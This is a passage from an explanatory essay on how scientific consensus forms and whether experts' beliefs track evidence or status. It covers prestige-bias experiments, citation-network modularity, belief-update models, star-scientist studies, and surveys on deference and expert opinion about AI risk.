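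Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, paired real papers of varying quality with invented author reputations, but the reviewers were AI models. They chose 600 submissions to cover the full range of human ratings at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Five models rated each paper from 0 to 10, once without an author description and once with each of three descriptions, ranging from "a less established researcher" to a senior one with over 100,000 citations.

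Four of the five models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was eminent. Papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 received 4.3 to 5.6 from the models, and papers rated 6.4 received 5.7 to 6.5. A large difference in quality therefore changed the models' ratings by only about a point, and an eminent author could add a substantial part of that. Human experts may use names differently, so this shows how such a study could work more than how people would behave in it.

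Zhao and colleagues also studied human ratings of more than 18,000 ICLR submissions. Ratings rose more steeply with the authors' reputation if the paper was already online as a preprint, where reviewers could find out who wrote it. This widened the rating gap between the least and most reputable authors by a small amount, 0.06 to 0.19 points. Authors chose whether to post preprints, and those who did tended to come from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

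The effect was largest near the borderline between acceptance and rejection. Many papers have ratings there, and even a small boost can move them from rejection to acceptance, so this result doesn't show that reviewers rely on names most when they are unsure.

### Recognisable authors, artificial statements and brief exposure

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. About 38 per cent of the ICLR papers that received a final decision had appeared as preprints before review began. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that could identify who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, rising to about 80 per cent for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Reviewers' own guesses, however, are often wrong. If reviewers in the "blind" group recognise famous authors, the two groups become more alike and the experiment underestimates the effect of names. *Bias at the Borderline*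 (2026) found that nearly all the prestige gap in decisions on borderline papers occurred where the rules allowed preprints.

*Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals, found that when authors could choose whether to hide their names, more prestigious first authors were less likely to do so. A reviewer who notices this pattern could treat a missing name as a sign of low status.

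Experiments with invented attributions need texts that either author could plausibly have written. Javdani and Chang therefore chose fairly obscure statements, many of them complex and open to interpretation. Fewer than a dozen participants wrote to say that they had spotted a wrong attribution. Names should matter most for statements like these, which readers can't easily check, so the results probably exaggerate how much economists rely on names within their own specialities. Readers may also interpret an ambiguous sentence about markets differently depending on whether they think a Marxist or a central banker wrote it. Some economists may therefore have disagreed with their interpretation of the statement, rather than rejecting the same claim because of its author.

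These experiments also record people's judgments after a single reading. In practice, toxicologists can return to an argument and test it for years, which should reduce the influence of its author's name. But a famous author may also attract more readers, students and citations over those years, so the advantage could grow instead. Finding out which happens requires studies that track how a field treats a scientist's work after the scientist's status changes.

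## Using citations and publication dates to find when a consensus formed

Following a field over many years also lets a researcher compare when its members agreed with when the evidence appeared. This comparison is better at ruling out causes of the agreement than confirming them. If toxicologists already agreed in 1990 that an additive was harmless, a study published in 1998 can't be what convinced them. If they agreed only after the study, it may have led to the agreement, but so may anything else that happened around then, such as the main doubter's retirement.

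Few fields have decades-old polls showing when their members came to agree. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) proposed using citations to find the date instead. They argued that the literature on a disputed claim splits into groups of papers that mostly cite each other. Once scientists treat the claim as settled, they build on it without reopening the dispute, and the splits account for less of the overall citation pattern.

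### From citations to a date

The method needs a database of papers and their reference lists, but nobody has to read the papers. The procedure below follows adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, who adapted it from Shwed and Bearman. (The lower-case "adams" is correct.)

1. Search the database for papers on the question.
2. Sort them into overlapping periods. adams and Light set the length of each period by the median age of the papers that scientists were citing at the time.
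3. Within each period, link each paper to the papers it cites.
4. Use an algorithm to divide this network into communities, which are groups of papers with many links among themselves and few to the rest.
5. Calculate the network's modularity, a measure of how sharply it divides into those communities.
6. Adjust for the size of the network, which also affects modularity.
7. Plot the result over time. A fall to a lasting low level marks the consensus.

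Modularity, usually written Q, compares the links inside communities with the number that chance would put there:

Q = sum over all communities of [links inside ÷ all links − (link ends inside ÷ all link ends)²]

Every link has two ends. The squared term is the expected share of links inside the community if each paper kept its number of links but connected at random.

Suppose three papers call an additive harmless and three call it harmful, with one link between each pair of papers in the same group. Each group then has three internal links. The table shows what happens as the number of links between the groups increases.

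| Links between the groups | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) | 0.36 |
| 3, one for each paper | 2 × (3/9 − 1/4) | 0.17 |
| 9, the most possible | The six papers now form one community: 15/15 − 1 | 0 |

A network can have high modularity without having real divisions. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, generated random networks of 1,000 points with five links each. In one of them, an algorithm that searched for the division with the highest modularity found 15 seemingly clear communities, although the network was built to have none. A new literature may therefore look divided before it has any rival camps.

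The adjustment for size can also mislead. adams and Light divide modularity by the natural logarithm of the number of papers. If a field grew from 100 papers to 10,000 while its raw modularity stayed at 0.6, its adjusted modularity would fall from 0.13 to 0.065, and the field would appear half as divided. That is right only if growth alone would have doubled the raw modularity, so a careful researcher would report the raw values too.

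### Spirals, cycles and flat lines

Shwed and Bearman tested the method on six claims that scientists now regard as facts and on two that were publicly contested in 2010, including the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), describes three patterns.

In a spiral, scientists settle the main question quickly and move on to new ones that the answer raises. Climate research followed this pattern. According to The Conversation, an online magazine written by academics, the citation network shows that researchers agreed in the early 1990s that humans were causing climate change, then turned to narrower questions such as how clouds behave in a warming climate.

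In a cycle, scientists keep returning to the same question without settling it, as they did with smoking and cancer in the 1950s. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat pattern, which Shwed and Bearman attribute to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, scientists accepted without dispute that coffee does not cause cancer.

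Comparing these curves with the dates of official reports gives a rough test of whether authority produced the agreement. As adams and Light note, the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came just after the sharp fall in modularity, so it can't have caused the fall. The panel's first report, in 1990, might have contributed. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came before modularity had settled, so it could have hastened the agreement, by collecting the evidence in one place or by making doubt less respectable.

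### Whether a citation means agreement

The method counts a citation that attacks a paper in the same way as one that relies on it. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, objected that this can change the result. In the example with six papers, modularity would fall from 0.36 to 0.17 even if the two new links between the groups were rebuttals, so an intensifying dispute would look like a growing consensus.

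In *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links*, Traag and Bruggeman (2008) had already developed a way to include hostile links. They applied it to alliances and disputes between countries from 1993 to 2001 and found six power blocs. When Bruggeman and his co-authors turned to science, they found that a small share of negative citations, typical of science, was enough to change the communities significantly. They argued that if positive and negative citations aren't distinguished, the communities are specialised subfields, not opposing camps. They also doubted that scientists who don't cite each other necessarily disagree.

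Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the purpose of the communities. They also called the proposed remedy self-defeating, because experts would have to decide which citations were hostile. Their method was meant to avoid relying on experts, who may belong to one of the camps.

They are right that the remedy is demanding, but that doesn't show that modularity measures disagreement, and one of their own cases suggests that it sometimes doesn't. The network showed surprisingly high contestation over smoking in the 1970s. Shwed needed interviews and a close reading of the texts to trace this to scientists who were working with the tobacco industry on a less hazardous cigarette. Presumably most of them accepted that ordinary cigarettes were hazardous. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, adds that their work helped lead researchers to discover the dangers of passive smoking.

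Using language models to label citations may avoid the dispute, since it doesn't require an expert from either camp. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model label citation sentences from 1,746 papers on natural language processing. It classed 21 per cent of the authors' own citations as supporting the cited work, 19 per cent as contrasting with it and 60 per cent as merely mentioning it. The model's agreement with the majority view of three human annotators was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

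That may not be accurate enough to settle the matter. For sentences written by AI models, the first judge labelled 11 to 17 per cent as contrasting, while a second judge labelled only 5 to 10 per cent. If a small share of negative citations can change how the communities are drawn, this disagreement between the judges could too. Liu and colleagues also count a citation as contrasting if the new paper only improves on an older method, which needn't involve a dispute about facts.

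In their main experiment, they removed citation sentences from the papers and asked six models to fill the gaps. Where the human author had written a contrasting citation, the model's replacement was contrasting only 35 to 51 per cent of the time. The models also cited authors further from the paper's own authors in the co-author network. If scientists let models draft their citations, future citation networks may show more links between separate groups and less criticism, even if nobody has changed their mind.

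### Research on children of same-sex parents

In 2013, as the US Supreme Court considered two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said there was considerable disagreement among sociologists about how children of same-sex couples fare. To check this, adams and Light used the citation method. They found 21,369 publications and analysed 19,430 of them.

Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Adams and Light date the consensus to after the mid-1990s in their results, but to early in the twenty-first century in their introduction. The method evidently gives a range of years more than a single date.

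Much of the literature they had collected was on other topics, such as same-sex twins or the development of gay teenagers. They therefore repeated the analysis on papers connected to the sources cited in three court briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. Only 523 publications were within one step of those sources. The pattern was the same, but the closer the sample was to those sources, the later the consensus appeared. From the late 1990s on, the curves were almost indistinguishable.

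Low modularity can't show what scientists agree on, so adams and Light also read the most cited papers from four periods. Those from the period ending in 1985 reported mixed findings, mostly from interviews with small samples. By 1990, researchers were comparing lesbian mothers with other single parents, to separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from the effect of divorce, and were starting to find no difference. The papers from 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly found none, and the few differences they reported favoured the children of same-sex parents.

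Critics such as the sociologist Mark Regnerus objected that the consensus was premature, because few of the studies used representative samples. In reply, adams and Light argue that critics who call the consensus premature accept that it exists. They also cite a 2015 reanalysis of Regnerus's own survey, which supported the conclusion of no difference.

Both answers are sound, but neither shows why researchers had agreed by the late 1990s. The 2015 reanalysis came too late to be the reason. The better comparison groups date from around 1990, which fits an evidence-driven consensus. But a change over the same years in what researchers found acceptable to say about gay parents would also fit, so timing can't distinguish the two explanations.

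### Reading the papers or asking the scientists

A more direct method is to read abstracts and count the positions they take. John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, did this for 11,944 climate abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97 per cent supported the view that humans were causing it.

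Unlike modularity, this count shows what the authors concluded. Both the count and the network indicate that the consensus existed by the early 1990s, but the abstracts start in 1991, so the count can't show how much earlier it formed. Abstracts that state no position are also hard to interpret. Scientists stop stating what everyone accepts, but they may also stay silent because the question is irrelevant to their paper or because they would rather not say.

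Language models could make such counts much less laborious. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) uses them on research into high-temperature superconductors, materials whose lack of electrical resistance physicists have long struggled to explain. It tracks the mix of proposed mechanisms in each decade since 1950 and the citations between them. Such a record shows which explanation gained support and whether the field became less divided.

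Polling scientists avoids having to infer their beliefs from papers. *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion and Extent of Agreement* (2024) describes a survey that Peter Vickers and colleagues ran in June 2023. They invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The scientists received the invitations from colleagues at their own institutions, and answering took about ten seconds. Of those invited, 6,807 (34 per cent) replied.

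Researchers could repeat a survey this quick every year and date a future consensus far more precisely than citations can, but it can't recover what scientists thought in 1990. The survey also reaches many people who have never studied the question. A geologist who agrees that a virus causes COVID-19 is almost certainly, and reasonably, deferring to virologists, so her answer adds little evidence to theirs. A researcher dating a consensus should therefore report specialists' answers separately.

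### Why the divisions disappeared

Even an accurate date doesn't show why a consensus formed. If the three authors who called the additive harmful retire, the next period contains only the other three papers and modularity falls to zero, just as it would if they had changed their minds because of the evidence. Authors can also make a literature look united by not citing critical papers, as Greenberg found in research on muscle disease.

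Modularity can fall for reasons unrelated to a disputed claim. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity generally rose in two HIV/AIDS journals between 1988 and 2008, but dropped abruptly in the late 1990s, after the journals began labelling articles by discipline. *The backbone of science* (2026) reports that modularity in a pared-down citation network for natural language processing peaked around 2008 and then declined. It attributes the decline to a sudden surge in papers and suggests that this is characteristic of AI-related fields. A researcher who applied the method to a question about AI could easily mistake the field's growth for agreement.

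Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, built networks of older papers by linking those that later papers cited together. In superstring theory, the network's modularity, or how sharply it divides into clusters, fell around the theory's breakthrough in the mid-1980s. They interpret such a fall as separate communities merging into a new field. However, physicists could draw on the same sources without agreeing that the theory was true.

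Nakajima and colleagues also have a useful way to find which papers accompany a fall in modularity. They draw 1,000 random samples from the papers in each period and check whether modularity tends to be lower in samples that include a given paper. If this were true of a paper reporting a decisive experiment, it would suggest that the experiment helped unite the field. But a textbook-style review that cites everyone could show the same pattern.

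### Dating the evidence separately

A researcher also needs a timeline of the evidence to compare with the consensus. She could ask people who haven't seen the modularity curve to list the main results, when each became known, and how strongly it supported the claim. People who had seen the curve might judge a result decisive because it came just before modularity fell.

Suppose the list for the additive contains a small rat study from 1985 with a likelihood ratio of 2, a study of factory workers from 1993 with a ratio of 5, and a large trial from 1999 with a ratio of 10. Starting from even odds, and if the studies are independent, the evidence justified 67 per cent confidence after the first study, 91 per cent after the second and 99 per cent after the third. If the field reached a consensus in 1990, the listed evidence justified only 67 per cent confidence at the time. That would be a reason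 to look for deference or pressure, though the experts may have had good evidence that the list omitted.

This comparison is reliable only if the dates are accurate. Suppose the toxicologists came to agree in 1990, and their papers take two years to appear. If a researcher groups the papers into five-year periods, the first period containing only papers written after the change runs from 1992 to 1996. A researcher who dated the consensus to the end of that period would think it followed the 1993 worker study, when it came three years before the study.

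Preprints, which scientists post online before a journal accepts them, can cause the opposite mistake. If the worker study had circulated as a preprint from 1989, it could have led to the agreement of 1990, but its journal date would seem to rule that out. Databases record these dates inconsistently. Nakajima and colleagues had to merge preprint and journal versions that appeared as separate papers, and the recorded year for some physics papers may be that of the preprint.

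Careful record-keeping can fix much of this for preprints, and blog posts usually carry a date. But a citation database that leaves out blogs will miss arguments made there, and authors may not cite the post that persuaded them. Private conversations are harder to trace because they usually leave no public record. At a conference dinner, a toxicologist may hear the results of the worker study two years before anyone can read them, or she may hear that the head of her institute considers the matter closed.

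## Whether beliefs move with new evidence or with status

A toxicologist at a conference dinner could become more confident that an additive is harmless because she learns of a result, or only because she learns that a powerful colleague thinks so. Publication dates can't show which of these changed her mind. Repeated surveys of the same experts might, if the researcher also knows what evidence and opinions reached them between surveys.

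### An equation with two pulls

Suppose toxicologists rate their confidence that the additive is harmless from 0 to 100, then rate it again some months later. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, use an equation that splits each person's change into two pulls:

change in belief = w × (evidence − belief) + s × (peers' view − belief) + error

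Here "evidence" is the rating that the evidence alone would justify, and "peers' view" is the average rating given by the colleagues whose opinions the person has seen. The weights w and s show how strongly each gap affects her rating. The error covers everything else, including careless answers.

Suppose the evidence justifies a rating of 80 and colleagues' ratings average 60. Ann's rating rises from 40 to 54, while Ben's falls from 70 to 69.

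- Ann: 40w + 20s = 14
- Ben: 10w − 10s = −1

Only w = 0.2 and s = 0.3 satisfy both equations. The evidence therefore accounts for 8 of Ann's 14 points and her colleagues for 6. Ben moved away from the evidence because his colleagues pulled him down by 3 points while the evidence pulled him up by 2. In real data no single pair of weights fits everyone, so researchers use regression to find the pair that minimizes the total squared error across many people and surveys.

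This works only if the evidence supports a different rating from the colleagues' average. If the colleagues also averaged 80, Ann's two gaps would both be 40 points, and a rise of 20 would show only that w and s add up to 0.5. Surveying more people wouldn't help if the two gaps matched for them too.

Careless answers can inflate the weights. If Ann's real confidence is 50 throughout but she enters 40 by mistake in the first survey, she will seem to have moved 10 points towards any evidence or colleagues above 40. A comparison group that received no news between the surveys would show how much of the movement comes from such mistakes.

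A positive s doesn't prove conformity either, because colleagues' ratings are evidence, especially if the colleagues have read a study that Ann hasn't.

### Errors that one person sees and errors that everyone sees

Salahshour and colleagues estimated both weights in an online experiment with 600 people in groups of four. Participants estimated the temperature of an imaginary room over 25 rounds and earned more money for accurate estimates. The temperature was a random, unitless number between 50 and 250 that stayed the same throughout. Everyone saw a thermometer that always showed the right number, but participants were warned that it might be unreliable. From the second round, they also saw the other three members' estimates from the previous round.

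Before seeing anyone else's answer, participants gave estimates that averaged 14 to 18 units too low, perhaps because the higher readings seemed implausibly hot for a room. The study tested whether talking to each other would correct this shared mistake.

In 49 control groups, the computer passed on estimates correctly. In 51 groups it added a separate random error, of up to 5 units either way, for each reader. In the other 50 it added the error before storing the estimate, so all three readers saw the same wrong number. If Ann entered 150, private errors might show her groupmates 146, 151 and 153, while a stored error might show all of them 153. (Salahshour and colleagues call these comprehension noise and production noise.)

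A group counted as agreeing on a wrong value if its members' estimates were, on average, within 5 units of the group's average, and that average was at least 5 units from the truth.

| | No added errors | Private errors | Stored errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the thermometer (w) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Weight on peers (s) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Groups that ever agreed on a wrong value | 53% | 49% | 54% |
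| Share of rounds spent agreeing on a wrong value | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |

Groups with stored errors spent more than twice as many rounds agreeing on a wrong value as groups with private errors (p = 0.016), although people in both gave their peers almost exactly the same weight. The difference arose because the average error in a round varies more when errors are stored. A single error has a variance of 10. With private errors, each of the four members reads three estimates, so a round contains 12 separate errors and their average has a variance of 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. With stored errors, a round contains only four, so the variance of their average is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5.

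Any two members of a stored-error group also share two of their three errors, so the errors they receive correlate at 2/3. Members tend to move in the same direction, and their new estimates carry the mistake into the next round. In these groups, the average error predicted where the group's estimate moved next. In groups with private errors it did not, though the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

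The comparison with the control groups is less clear. They agreed on a wrong value in 16.2 per cent of rounds, and the gap between that and 21.7 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The benefit of private errors may have offset the harm from stored errors, since groups with private errors were more likely than control groups to abandon a wrong agreement. The stored errors also typically averaged only about 1.6 units in a round, too little to push an accurate group 5 units off in one step. They probably prolonged mistakes that began with the low first estimates.

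The thermometer's reading never changed, so it gave people no new information after the first round, and those who already trusted it had no reason to move closer to it. The near-zero weights therefore don't show that people ignored the thermometer. Here, w measures whether people who had departed from the reading came back to it, and mostly they didn't.

Together, the two weights explain how a group's members can come to agree faster than they become accurate. When members of a control group move towards each other, their movements cancel out in the group's average, so only w brings that average closer to the truth. If everyone followed the control weights exactly, five updates would remove about 92 per cent of the differences between members but only 18 per cent of the error they shared.

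Two fields could therefore have the same s but differ greatly in how likely they are to settle on a mistake. If a toxicologist mishears a figure in a talk, the mistake affects mainly her, but a wrong figure in a popular review misleads everyone who relies on it. A researcher who has estimated s still needs to trace where the field's information comes from.

### How far psychologists moved after replications

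Salahshour and colleagues knew the right answer because they had set the temperature. With real experts, the researcher has to calculate what the new evidence justifies. McDiarmid (2021), in *Pscyologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence*, did this for 1,096 psychologists. (The misspellings are in the original title.)

The psychologists first read summaries of up to three published findings. For each, they estimated the size of the effect in standard deviations and the probability that it was larger than 0.1, which McDiarmid treated as the upper limit of a trivial effect. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the results of large studies that had repeated the original experiments, and gave new estimates. At the start, a randomly chosen group had also read the plans for these replications and predicted how they would revise their views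 after each of six possible results.

McDiarmid's Bayesian standard treats a psychologist's first belief and the replication result as two estimates of the same effect. It averages them, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is 0.25 and she is 85 per cent sure that the effect is larger than 0.1. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is 0.145 and its precision is about 48. The replication's estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, so its precision is 400.

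If the replication is the only new evidence, it should therefore receive 400 ÷ 448, or 89 per cent, of the weight, so w for her best guess in the update equation should be 0.89. Her best guess should fall to 0.07, and her probability that the effect is larger than 0.1 should fall from 85 to 27 per cent. A less precise replication, or a more confident starting belief, would justify a smaller w.

McDiarmid found that the psychologists changed their beliefs substantially in the direction of the evidence, but by less than this standard required, whether their confidence should have risen or fallen. UC Merced (2021), where one of the study's co-authors works, reports that the psychologists had accurately predicted how much their beliefs would change. Their beliefs changed no less when results differed from their expectations, and those with a personal stake in a finding showed no sign of resisting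 the evidence more than others.

The psychologists accurately predicted how much they would change their beliefs. Someone who resists unwelcome results should change her beliefs less than she had predicted before seeing them. The psychologists' failure to change their beliefs enough therefore looks more like a general tendency to give replications too little weight than an effort to protect particular beliefs.

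Moving less than the standard requires may not be a mistake, because the standard assumes that psychologists trust the replication completely. Those who suspect that it tested a slightly different effect should move less. The study also can't show how much of the movement was a response to the evidence alone. The replication results had become public before the second survey, so some psychologists may have heard their colleagues' verdicts first, and McDiarmid did not measure how much their peers influenced them.

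### What a prestigious appointment does to papers already in print

The opposite approach is to find an event that changes a scientist's status but not her evidence. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) used appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that funds leading biomedical researchers, as such events. The title refers to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more credit than others for work of the same quality.

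An appointment brings a large research budget, which may improve a scientist's later work. Azoulay and colleagues therefore focused on papers the scientist had published before the appointment, since neither the money nor the honour could change their contents. They looked for a "twin" for each paper, written by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. Each twin had appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, listed its scientist in the same authorship position, and had almost the same number of citations up to the year before the appointment. The researchers found twins for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

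When the researchers compared papers written after the appointment and matched them mainly on the scientists' records, appointees' papers seemed to gain about 10 extra citations each. Requiring each matched pair to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage.

The effect on papers already in print was small overall and appeared mainly in those published the year before the appointment. These received about 3 more citations than their twins in the first year and 24 more over ten years. The twins averaged 68 citations, so the gain would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

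The boost was larger for papers in less prestigious journals, on newer topics and by less eminent scientists. Under Bayes' rule, readers can reasonably give an author's reputation more weight when the work is hard to judge, so this pattern doesn't show that they gave the appointment too much weight.

The matching is also weakest for recent papers, because a paper that has been out for a few months has few citations to match on. The selection committee consisted almost entirely of members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Azoulay and colleagues found that elite scientists contributed no more than their expected share of the extra citations, so committee members are unlikely to have been just citing their own choices. But they may have recognised work that was about to become influential.

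An appointment may also attract readers to a paper without persuading any of them.

### Who enters a field after a star dies

A scientist's death removes a source of status without adding any evidence about her subject. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

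They first identified the small subfields in which each star had worked. They started with papers from the star's last five years on which she was the last author, who is usually the head of the laboratory. An algorithm then found papers on similar topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never dealt with the star.

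This produced 3,076 subfields. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields of stars who had not died, built the same way from papers in the same journals and years. The starting papers had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars' ages differed by at most five years. Publication rates in the two sets followed similar trends until the deaths.

After a star died, the number of papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on its central topics but drew on different literature. The work by non-collaborators was also unusually influential. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1 per cent rose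 by 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase.

The stars could seldom have kept these people out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that assess grant applications, and another three edited journals. But the growth was 13 per cent after the death of a star in the more cited half, compared with 4 per cent in the less cited half. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure. An outsider might also avoid a topic because she expects the star to solve its best problems first, which would be a sensible career choice rather than conformity.

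Some evidence suggested that the star's collaborators could take over as gatekeepers. Among the more highly cited stars, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels, and did not rise where more had. The second estimate is imprecise, and these comparisons are correlational because collaborators were not randomly assigned to panels.

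None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn accepted views, and the study measured what people published, not what they believed. The clearest result is that a star's presence seems to keep outsiders away. A survey ten years after the star's death could therefore find less agreement even if every earlier member still held the same view.

### Events that carry only evidence or only status

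A fair test needs some events that change only the evidence and others that change only status. Suppose a large trial finds the additive harmless, and on the same day the most admired toxicologist in the field endorses the result. Ann's confidence that the additive is harmless rises by 15 points. It might have risen just as much without the endorsement, or without her understanding the trial. We can't tell from the update equation which is true, because the evidence and status changed together.

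Most real events combine status with other things that could change beliefs. Famous teams run many of the largest trials, prestigious journals publish them, and colleagues comment within hours. Well-known researchers also react to a new AI model as soon as it is released. When a respected scientist changes her mind, she usually gives reasons, which could persuade colleagues regardless of her status. An appointment raises a scientist's status, but it is also evidence that her work is good, because a committee of experts has examined it. When a star scientist dies, her field loses her knowledge, her laboratory and a competitor for funds, as well as her influence.

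The accident that replaced some authors' names with "et al." in announcements of internet standards came closer to changing only status, because the proposals stayed the same. Researchers can separate status from evidence more cleanly by randomly assigning names to arguments or randomly deciding who hears what. For example, they could send one group of toxicologists the trial's results without names, tell a second group only that the admired toxicologist now considers the additive harmless, give a third both messages, and send a fourth nothing.

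If average confidence rose by 11 points in the first group, 5 in the second and 1 in the fourth, the results alone would account for 10 points and the endorsement alone for 4. The third group would show whether the endorsement still mattered to people who could read the results.

Even those 4 points might be justified, because the admired toxicologist may know something the others don't. The researchers could reduce this possibility by choosing an endorser who has seen only evidence that every participant has already read. They would also need to know her track record, because a good one could justify some of the movement.

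Where random assignment isn't possible, timing can help. A researcher could survey toxicologists as soon as they have read the trial, before anyone has commented, and again a month later. Any change in their views by the first survey would mostly reflect the trial, along with any prestige attached to its authors and journal. Any change after that could reflect colleagues' opinions, but it could also come from reading the trial more carefully or learning about a flaw that a colleague found.

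## Where people's beliefs about AI risk come from

Many of the people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, know each other, read the same websites and get money from the same funders. Critics say this explains much of their agreement. There is much less data here than for economists or astronomers, but one small survey asked people whose judgment on AI they trust, and another asked experts how much they know about the arguments about AI risk.

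### Whom forum users said they deferred to

Many users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing as much good as possible, discuss AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will transform the world. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. If everyone relied on the same ten or so people, users who treated each quoted figure as new evidence would become too confident.

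A commenter on Clarke's post described a chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. Almost none explained why, but a couple said that smart people they knew were saying it, and traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The forecast came true about a year later, but it was still one man's judgment repeated by many people.

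Clarke invited users of this forum and of LessWrong, a related site, to name the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 people answered in October 2022. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy who had published a long forecast in 2020. Each was given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order only slightly.

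Clarke also grouped the answers, because some of these people rely on similar assumptions. One group, for Open Philanthropy, included Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report. Another included Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. The grouping matters because a respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have had little more to go on than one who named only Cotra. If the three people's errors correlate at 0.5, their judgments together provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

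The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of forum users. Clarke also points out that the line between deferring and having one's own view is vague, since nobody has settled how much of an argument a person must check before the conclusion counts as theirs. Some respondents may have claimed a view of their own because it sounds impressive. One later wrote that they might have done this with a view they had partly absorbed from a group they spent time with.

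A commenter on the results suspected that some of the less popular sources defer to the popular ones, so the survey probably understates how concentrated the deference was. By early 2025, Cotra, the most popular source, was herself relying heavily on Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and on engineers there and at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. She thought they understood the main arguments as well as she did and had much more practical experience with new systems. That is a sensible reason to defer, but anyone who averaged her forecast with Greenblatt's would count part of his twice. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its ranking is best read as a record of whom people deferred to at the time.

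### Knowing the arguments and being worried by them

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about knowledge instead of trust. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who took part rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew various technical terms.

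Field describes two clusters of opinion. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters group statements rather than people, and many people presumably agree with some statements from each. For example, agreement that human-level AI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 or weaker with every other statement.

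Most of the experts knew little about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew more were somewhat less likely to think that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn AI off (−0.30). Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

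Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read it, and people who join a worried group can pick up both the vocabulary and the worry there. The make-up of the sample could also produce much of the pattern. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Suppose all ten know the term "scalable oversight" and none thinks people can always turn AI off. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 other experts know the term, and that 40 per cent of the 100 think people can always turn AI off, whether or not they know the term. Then 24 per cent of all those who know the term will think so, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't, even though learning it changed nobody's mind. Field's figure for those who know the term is 15 per cent, but in a group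 this small the difference is about two people.

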